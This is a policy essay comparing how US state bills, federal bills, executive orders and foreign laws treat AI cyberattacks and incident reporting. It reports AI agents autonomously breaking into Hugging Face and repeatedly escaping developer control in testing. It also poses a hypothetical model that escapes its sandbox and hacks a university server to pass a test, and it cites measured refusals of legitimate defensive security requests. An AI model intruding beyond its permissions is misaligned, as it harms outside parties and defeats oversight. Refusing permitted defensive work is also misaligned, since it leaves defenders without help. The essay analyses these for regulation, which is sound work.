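Most other lawmakers have followed either California or the EU code. Illinois copied California's definition. Executive orders from Presidents Biden and Trump, like the EU code, addressed how well a model can hack. Two bills in Congress don't fully fit either approach.

### Illinois: California's trigger with a yearly audit

Under Illinois's SB 315, as passed by the state senate, a cyberattack counts if a model engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition has the same casualty and property thresholds as California's and New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "virtually identical" to theirs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three states also share one list of reportable incidents.

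Suppose a gang gets a model to write malware that shuts down the cranes and cold stores at a large container port, and $1.4 billion of cargo spoils. The gang chooses the port, tests the code and releases it. Because people supervise the attack throughout, it falls outside both Illinois's and California's definitions.

Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

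The audit makes a company's promises about cyber risk more reliable but not broader. If a framework promises to test whether a model can break into a bank unsupervised, the auditor can find that the company skipped the test. But the auditor has no rule to apply if the framework doesn't cover malware that a model writes for human criminals. The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks and disclosures. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor who discovered an unreported attack would have to mention it only if it showed a departure from the framework or the disclosure rules.

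Illinois has a better way than California to revisit the wording. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report to legislators each January, with any updates to the act that it recommends. Those updates could include changes to the cyber item, whereas California's yearly review considers only which models and developers the law covers.

### The FRONTIER Act and help with a "cyber weapon"

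Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill keeps SB 53's casualty and property thresholds and its item on unsupervised cyberattacks. It also covers a model that provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

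The words "or cyber weapon" would undo much of what California's drafters did when they deleted "assist" in September 2025. The port attack would count because the model helped the gang develop the malware. The help would not have to be expert-level, although SB 53 requires that for weapons.

The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". On a narrow reading, a cyber weapon is code built to damage or disable something, such as the port malware. A broad reading would include any exploit, even one that only lets the attacker in. If the model wrote an email that tricked a port employee into giving up a password, it would be hard to call the email a weapon, even if the attack that followed spoiled a lot of cargo. SB 1047's phrase "precise instructions" would have raised similar arguments about the email, but it clearly covered a plan of attack, which "cyber weapon" may not.

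The bill would also make theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model reportable even if nobody is injured or killed, whereas the state laws require injury or death. Arnold and Llerena argued the same month that lawmakers should include both events even when nobody has been harmed. The bill does not define "loss of control", but a model that left its sandbox and began probing someone else's servers would plausibly qualify before it had damaged anything.

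The definition would have greater consequences than under any of the state laws. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also face assessments by licensed verification organisations. The organisations would judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

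A test that weighs harms against benefits is hard to apply to hacking ability. The skill that lets a criminal find a flaw in a port's software also lets the software's maker find and repair it first, so an AI developer could count the repairs as a benefit. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends largely on whether ports install the repairs before criminals attack, which the AI developer can't control.

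The bill would cover some companies that the state laws mostly exempt. A developer with $50 million in revenue would count as large under the bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, whereas the state laws count a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, but she hasn't released the full text, so the wording on cyber weapons could still change.

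### Hacking ability as the trigger: two executive orders

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such a risk was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities.

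Under this definition, a model that could find and exploit flaws in many kinds of software would have qualified, whoever was using it and even if nobody had attacked the port or planned to.

In practice, computing power determined who had to report, and the cyber wording mainly affected what they disclosed. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the figure the state laws later used), with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies with models above these thresholds had to tell the government how they protected their weights and what their safety tests had found, including tests of whether a model could discover vulnerabilities and write exploits for them.

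The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The definition has had no legal force since.

Trump's own order, signed on 2 June 2026, returned to hacking ability as the trigger. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Before a model's wider release, they work with developers that agree to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,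 2026) adds that the order makes prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks a priority, which puts legal pressure on attackers rather than on the companies whose models they use.

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below it, and keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or which models have crossed it. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to know whether its model crosses the threshold can decline.

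### Threats to critical infrastructure: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part. Companies that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would gather evidence on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".

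The bill's definition of that term includes a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon, and loss of control, but it doesn't name cyberattacks. It also includes attempts. The port attack would therefore qualify even though people directed it, and even if the port's engineers had stopped it in time.

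The bill sets no minimum for casualties or losses, or for what counts as a "threat". A scheduling program that occasionally sent cranes to the wrong berth could be a threat to the reliability of infrastructure, even if no hacking were involved. Congress has not passed the bill, and it too will lapse in January.

### Countries without a cyber trigger

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so it has no such trigger. Its AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability under agreements with the companies that make them. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but it doesn't require a model's developer to assess or report anything.

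South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system trained above a set amount of computing power. The requirement does not mention cyberattacks, so a Korean developer would have to decide for itself whether malware for port cranes was among the risks to assess.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with content, training data and users' personal information. They contain no trigger based on hacking ability or on losses from an attack. A separate safety framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the risks, but the framework is voluntary.

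### Should SB 53 become the federal standard?

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have already created "essentially a national framework". The same few companies sell in all three states, and their definitions match. Whether Congress should copy them remains an open question.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, makes the main argument for SB 53's approach, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recommends California's experience as evidence for federal policy. It also says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and calls on California to make sure that the government hears enough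 about serious incidents. One co-author, Cuéllar, helped lead the panel behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, so this is a friendly assessment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objected that the act has no systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments and sets no minimum for those commitments. It also wanted emergency powers, and an agency able to update the rules, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees.

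The last of these objections matters most for the cyber trigger. California can put "assist" back in a single legislative session, but a federal act with the same wording might exclude human-directed attacks for years while models got better at helping with them. The group didn't criticise the cyber wording, though one reason it gave for acting was that companies had found their models "being used for offensive cyberattacks".

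The FRONTIER Act meets several of these objections through audits, minimum requirements for frameworks and emergency orders. It does less about updating, because its rule-making section lets a Commerce Department official raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not change what counts as a catastrophic risk.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want it to displace state rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the aim as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A discussion draft in June would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and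 incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would override, according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

For cyberattacks, the immediate effect would be wider coverage, because the federal definition includes help with cyber weapons and the state definitions don't. But states could no longer go further, so California could not carry out its plans to require reports of less destructive intrusions.

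On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could differ from clause to clause. Illinois, for example, has a 72-hour reporting deadline but a narrower cyber definition than the July bill.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about rules that bind a handful of frontier developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case on 1 December. He called for a harmonised national approach and warned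 that states might adopt conflicting definitions. So far, states have adopted consistent definitions for frontier models.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad pre-emption on the same panel but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Large cyberattacks are an obvious example. His own bill, HB 286, would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. Michigan legislators have also proposed a frontier AI bill, which Americans for Responsible Innovation cites for its third-party audits.

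Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also on the panel, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. No enacted state law covers assisted cyberattacks, so for those Congress would have to look to its own bills, to Europe or to the vetoed SB 1047.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What must happen | Does a human attacker's use count? | Threshold |
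|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | A foreseeable and material risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it | The same, or a risk from non-public help with a cyber weapon | Yes, if the model helps with a cyber weapon | Same as Illinois |
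| Executive order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | A model can enable powerful offensive cyber operations, or someone could easily modify it to do so | Yes | No loss needed; reporting applied above 10^26 training operations |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | A model reaches a set score for advanced cyber capabilities | Yes, since only the model's ability matters | Classified |
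| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not passed | An incident or attempt that threatens critical infrastructure, among other harms | Yes | No minimum loss |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | No cyber trigger; a general duty to manage risks | Not specified | Computing power used in training |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | No cyber trigger | Not applicable | None |

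## The case for counting intrusions before serious damage

No American state law requires a developer to report a break-in by its model simply because it happened. California officials concluded that even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Since then, lawyers, Newsom's advisers and OpenAI have proposed that California be notified of such intrusions even if they do little damage.

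Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on difficult biology questions. The model infers that a professor probably keeps the answers on a university server, gets past the login page and copies the file. Cleaning up costs the university $40,000, and nobody is hurt. The developer now knows that the model can get out of its sandbox and will break into a stranger's computer to pass a test. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report either fact unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

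Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI, a legal research institute, argue that a duty to report only mass harm gives the state little information it wouldn't get anyway. If an attack injures 60 people, the police and the newspapers will know about it before the developer's report arrives. The university case might never become public, although regulators could learn more from it about what could go wrong next. Regulators know far less about these models than the companies do, and Arnold and Llerena want reports to narrow that gap while there is still time to act on them.

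The argument is a little overstated, because a report on a disaster can still identify whose model caused it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Still, a state that wants to prevent a disaster needs a report of the intrusion more than a later report of the damage.

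### LawAI's proposal: report what would change the state's understanding

Arnold and Llerena would tie reporting to the events most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest counting events that are unexpected, point to advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. The university break-in qualifies on all three grounds. A break-in might not qualify if researchers already knew the model could do such things and had already studied the flaw involved.

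Supporters of earlier reporting would always require reports of stolen weights and of a loss of control, even if no harm followed. But they don't want the whole duty to depend on "loss of control" or "deception", because both are hard to prove. Deciding whether the biology model deceived its developer requires knowing whether it hid what it was doing, and deciding whether the event raised the risk of catastrophe requires knowing how the model got out. Under SB 53, the developer has to settle these questions before it owes the state a report, even though the report is meant to help settle them.

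The LawAI proposal would also let officials adjust the list by regulation, because some kinds of incident will become routine and stop being informative, and nobody can predict which kinds will matter in two years. This power is essential to the proposal, since "unexpected" is too vague to enforce alone. A developer that had predicted in its own framework that its models might escape could say that an escape was expected.

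A longer list of reportable incidents would achieve little if the reports contained no more detail than they do now. According to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report need only include the date, the developer's reasons for treating the event as a critical safety incident, whether the event was associated with internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A few lines would be enough to report the university case.

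Arnold and Llerena would ask several questions that such lines leave out: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, which safeguards the testers had switched off, how long the developer took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. The answers affect how serious the event is. A model that uses an open network connection after someone has told it to win at any cost is less worrying than one that defeats a well-built sandbox during routine work. Officials can't foresee every question, so Arnold and Llerena would also give them power to investigate.

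Their remaining change would affect which models the state learns about. Transparency duties mostly apply when a company releases a product, but companies use their most capable models in-house first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A rule triggered by release would have missed the biology model, which had no customers.

### OpenAI's proposal: report attacks on other people's secrets

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal and international safety frameworks as complying with state law. A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

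It proposed adding conduct by a model that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording doesn't require deaths, a minimum loss or proof of deception. It is also easier to apply than LawAI's test. An engineer can tell from the logs of the biology test whether the model got past the university's login and whether the file was private, without having to work out what the model intended. The word "could" probably extends the duty to some failed attempts.

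But both conditions have to be met, and the second is narrow. Security specialists try to protect the secrecy of data, its accuracy, and people's ability to use it when needed, but OpenAI's wording covers only secrecy. If the model had wiped the university's admissions records without reading them, or flooded the network until it went down, the developer could argue that no confidential information was at stake. The reference to a third party also leaves out a model that escapes its sandbox and moves through its developer's own network, which is how an attack on someone else may begin.

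### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as that summer's hacks. He also asked how to require outside evaluators, independent checks on companies' frameworks and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, contained versions of some of these measures.

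The result was an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the report would extend disclosure to loss-of-control events, and gives the Hugging Face attack as the example. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the reporting proposal only as "expand safety incident reporting" and gives no figure for casualties or losses.

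A rule based on loss of control would face the problem that Arnold and Llerena described in July. The developer in the university case could say that it never lost control, because an engineer noticed the break-in that afternoon and ended the test, but the university would probably disagree. A bill could avoid this dispute by counting any access to an outsider's system that no human had approved, whatever happened afterwards.

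The report would also cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Speed matters if other organisations are still exposed, since the model may have used a flaw that also exists on their servers. Arnold and Llerena think only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response, and that an event like the Hugging Face breach might allow a slower report. They would accept a brief notice first and the details later where a deadline would take engineers away from fixing the problem. A 48-hour rule could work that way if the bill specifies the minimum contents of the first notice.

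The short deadline makes more sense alongside the report's proposed emergency power, which would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent danger if its developer can't or won't contain it. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. A state that hears of an intrusion 15 days later can't use this power during the intrusion.

Reporting and shutdown shouldn't share a trigger. A report takes a few hours of work, whereas a shutdown order could cut off every hospital and business that relies on the model. Arnold and Llerena apply the same reasoning to disclosure, pairing broad triggers with light duties and narrow triggers with heavier ones. The biology model's break-in is a good reason to file a report but would not justify a shutdown if the developer had already ended the test. If legislators used one definition for both,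 they would have to choose between receiving too few reports and threatening companies with shutdowns over small events.

The report would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53.

The proposals differ on borderline cases. The results below follow from their published descriptions, and a bill could change any result.

| Event | SB 53 now | LawAI | OpenAI | November report |
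|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test copies a private file from a university server | Not reportable, unless it deceived its developer and so raised catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable | Probably reportable, as a loss of control |
| Model escapes its sandbox but reaches no outside system | Same | Reportable | Probably not | Probably |
| Model wipes the university's records without reading them | Same | Reportable | Unclear | Probably |
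| Customer directs a released model to break into the university | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows a new ability or a failure of safeguards | Unclear | Probably not |

The last row shows that lowering the damage threshold doesn't settle whether help to a human attacker should count. LawAI's test covers some of that help because it depends on what the event reveals, not on who was in charge. "Loss of control" would exclude most of it.

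### Too many reports

A trigger that covered every unauthorised access would generate a large number of reports. Developers run many agents, and some will request files they have no right to open or try a password that doesn't work. Even a failed login might count under a definition of access as broad as the one in New York's penal law. An office that receives thousands of such reports may overlook a serious incident.

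The proposals already filter out some minor incidents. OpenAI's requires a threat to confidential information, and LawAI's excludes events from which nothing can be learned. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters. Failed logins could go into SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk, and the 48-hour notice could be kept for successful intrusions.

The number of serious cases so far looks manageable. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If a handful of developers each had a similar total, the state would receive only a few hundred reports. That estimate covers only tests, and a rule that also covered attacks by paying customers could bring in far more. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ziosi and colleagues describe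 how to sort incident information as one of the choices California has to make early, because it will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Over-reporting is therefore a good reason to draft carefully and hire staff, but not to wait for 50 casualties.

### Punishing companies that speak up

OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack that no state law clearly required. In November the attorney general sued the company, and the complaint drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer to say as little as possible. Before the lawsuit, Arnold and Llerena wrote that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

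Requiring every developer to report removes part of that disadvantage. OpenAI complained that the suit seemed to "single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab had found, and the state can check that claim only if every lab has to report. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure also seems to have been incomplete, since it gave the attorney general a higher total than it had made public.

Even when reporting is mandatory, a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If reports lead to lawsuits, a developer saves money by keeping fewer logs and running easier tests. Arnold and Llerena want the law to set a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by looking less carefully. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. The November report's independent evaluators, who would examine models throughout training and deployment,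 might also help, since they would have less reason to ignore problems.

SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Legislators could rule out that use for prompt and complete reports of small intrusions. This would probably bring in more information but weaken lawsuits against companies that had been careless.

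### Trade secrets

A useful report on the university break-in would describe an unreleased model, the developer's test environment and the safeguards the developer had turned off, all of which would interest competitors. It would also describe the weakness in the university's login page, which would interest criminals.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". Extending this rule to detailed intrusion reports would be simple. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear guarantees of confidentiality, but they warn against secrecy that keeps the information inside one state agency with little authority. They want states to pass the important reports to governors, legislators and federal officials, and to warn other organisations that run the same vulnerable software. A report could be split so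 that everyone who has to repair the flaw learns of it quickly, while only a few officials see the details of the model.

### Large companies writing their own rules

It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company proposes the rule that will govern it. OpenAI's wording fits the incident that had just embarrassed it, an attack on another company's confidential data. OpenAI had already made that incident public, so adopting the wording would place little extra burden on it for that incident, while its rivals would have to disclose their own incidents.

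A company's motive for proposing a definition is weak evidence of whether the definition is good. It is better to check what the wording leaves out, and OpenAI's omits destroyed data, disabled networks and escapes that don't reach a third party. Legislators could keep its concrete language about security controls and drop the condition about confidential information. The rule would then cover more than OpenAI asked for and be no harder to apply.

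Large companies could also favour reporting rules because smaller competitors find them more expensive, but this concern has little force here because the duty would apply only to frontier developers, and the cost of writing up an intrusion is tiny compared with what they spend on training. A small frontier developer would have more reason to worry about the parts of the November report on licensed auditors and continuous evaluation.

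### Where the legislation stands

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. State senators had questioned AI executives and auditors at a hearing in October, and *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes a legislature that wanted to do much more. But the two-year session ended on 30 November, and every pending bill expired.

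Newsom tried to get legislation passed before his term ends on 4 January. He said on 23 November that his administration had drafted it, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he told the Sacramento Press Club the next administration would finish the work, but "five, six months later". His office had apparently not published the draft by early December, so the public couldn't test its definition of a reportable intrusion against cases like the university's.

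He also raised the possibility of a special session, which a governor can call outside the normal calendar. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, told KALW he thought this unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). The new legislature is due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, mainly to organise itself, and then recess until 4 January. Members can introduce bills at the December meeting, but they would have to return early from recess to pass one.

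Newsom's fallback is an executive order. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on 2 December that the order would let agencies speed up implementing new AI rules before legislators pass them. Agencies could use the time to hire staff or design a reporting form. But they couldn't make the university break-in reportable, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident and only the legislature can amend that law.

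The decision therefore falls to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra and the new legislature. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), he said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and a policy director at LawAI both praised the November report. Anthropic was more guarded. Its global affairs chief, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation.

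Wiener won't be there to sponsor the bill, because voters elected him to Congress in November, but the votes are probably available without him. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of a podcast that supports the plan, Wiblin says that the Assembly speaker has called AI safety a top priority and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. A California bill passed in the spring normally takes effect the following January, but a two-thirds vote would let it take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

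## The case against cyber capability as a trigger

A duty to report intrusions applies only after a model has broken into something. The EU code applies earlier, because a model's hacking skill alone is enough to trigger the code's duties. Many security researchers, makers of open models and policy scholars think hacking skill is the wrong thing to regulate.

The security engineer Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can already use existing models to mount sophisticated cyberattacks. He argues that nobody can prevent this by controlling the models, so governments should work on limiting the damage.

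### The same skill finds flaws and fixes them

Suppose a few thousand dental clinics use the same backup program, and a flaw in it lets strangers read patients' files. As with the port software under the FRONTIER Act, a model that can find the flaw will help both a thief and the program's maker. Both may want the model to write an exploit, because the thief needs one to break in and the maker can use one to check that the flaw is real.

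In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Mythos. It acknowledged that the improvements that help the model patch vulnerabilities "also make it substantially more effective at exploiting them" (quoted in Ahmad, 2026). A law triggered by cyber capability would therefore apply to models used for defence as much as to models used for attack.

Defenders have reported large gains. Rescorla cites Mozilla as reporting that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, under a headline that credited AI with helping to find 81 Firefox flaws and 948 Linux exploits. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that AI could open up vulnerability finding to many more people, as tools such as IDA Pro did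 for the slow manual work of figuring out how a finished program functions.

Some of the claimed gains are hard to confirm. Early in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the research firm VulnCheck could tie only one publicly catalogued flaw directly to the programme. That count is a weak check, since a flaw may enter the catalogue long after it is fixed.

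Timing is a bigger problem for the critics. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they can use similar tools to find the same flaws before the owners install fixes. He discounts Mozilla's success because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Supporters of a capability trigger can cite that early access as evidence, since a developer can only offer it if it knows what its model can do before release, and a duty to assess hacking skill would require every frontier developer to find out.

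### What a test can't show

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge misuse by examining a model alone. Their example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email looks ordinary, and the model that writes it has no access to the web page behind the link. The only way to stop a model from writing such emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. They concluded that there is no point in testing whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes".

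For the dental clinics, a test might show that a model finds the backup flaw in seven attempts out of ten. It would not show whether thieves will attack the clinics, or whether they could have found the flaw without the model. The second question is about marginal risk. In 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Kudelski Security's *A reasoned take on Mythos for security leaders* argued similarly about Mythos in April 2026 that people could already identify such flaws with skill, ordinary tools or the AI then available.

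Since 2024, models have become able to carry out much more of an attack. By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that two models, Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could complete its simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish, according to profserious in *The 'Mythos Moment'*. The phishing example fits these models poorly, because a model that carries out the whole break-in has access to far more than one harmless fragment of it. The model may still be unable to tell whether the network's owner asked for the attack as a test. Success in a simulation also doesn't establish how often the model would succeed against a real company whose staff respond to alarms.

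Some sceptics now make a narrower claim about marginal risk. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, O'Connor (2026) recounts a discussion with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. Both think that well-designed software built around older models could already do what Mythos does, and that the change is "how little engineering it now takes". Under the EU code, that change would be a reason to count the capability, because the code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers, and the engineering an attack requires is one of those barriers.

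Narayanan and Kapoor do support having outsiders test models, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their example was a model that automates a complex attack from the first research to hiding the traces, and the institute's simulation comes fairly close to that. They would use the warning to strengthen defences outside the model, whereas the EU code requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk and report to the AI Office. The critics have a point about where the information should go, because a report to a regulator doesn't by itself help the company that makes the backup program.

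### Models that anyone can download

In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047. All three support openly available AI, and Hugging Face hosts many downloadable models. They said the developer of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that it was unreasonable to expect makers of open models to control their users.

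R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described it as an attack on open source. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that publishing a model's weights improves security by letting outsiders find and fix its weaknesses.

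A trigger based on hacking skill is harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones, because a developer loses control of its safeguards once it publishes the weights. If a law requires safeguards that last, developers may be unable to publish the weights of a model that hacks well.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) answered part of this objection by limiting SB 1047's shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but this did not settle what a developer owed for misuse by strangers. Supporters reply more convincingly that a developer unable to recall its model has more reason to test it before release. The word-processor comparison was also stronger in 2024 than it is now, since no word processor can break into a company's network. The enacted state laws require assessment and disclosure but do not forbid publication, so the threat to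 open models comes mainly from rules like the EU code's, which require the remaining risk to be acceptable.

Rescorla's 2026 argument is harder to answer. He argues that capable open models already exist, so people with illegal purposes will get them whatever the law says. He estimates that the best Chinese open models have historically trailed the leading closed ones by roughly six months to a year, though he notes that the recent GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 compete on some tasks. Holding back a dangerous closed model might therefore give defenders only a few months, which is still useful if the dental clinics install their updates in that time. Wiener himself told Mission Local in 2026 that "the genie is out of the bottle" with open models.

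### Defenders whom the safeguards turn away

When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July 2026 break-in, they first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder. According to *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, a blog post by the security company Vectra AI, the staff then switched to GLM 5.2 and ran it on their own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. LaPorte pointed out in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved* that the attacker had no usage policy to obey.

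*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often models fail to help with legitimate security work. It used 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Across three models, 12.2 percent of the requests did not get a proper answer. The rate was 43.8 percent for "hardening", which means closing off ways into a system, and 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software.

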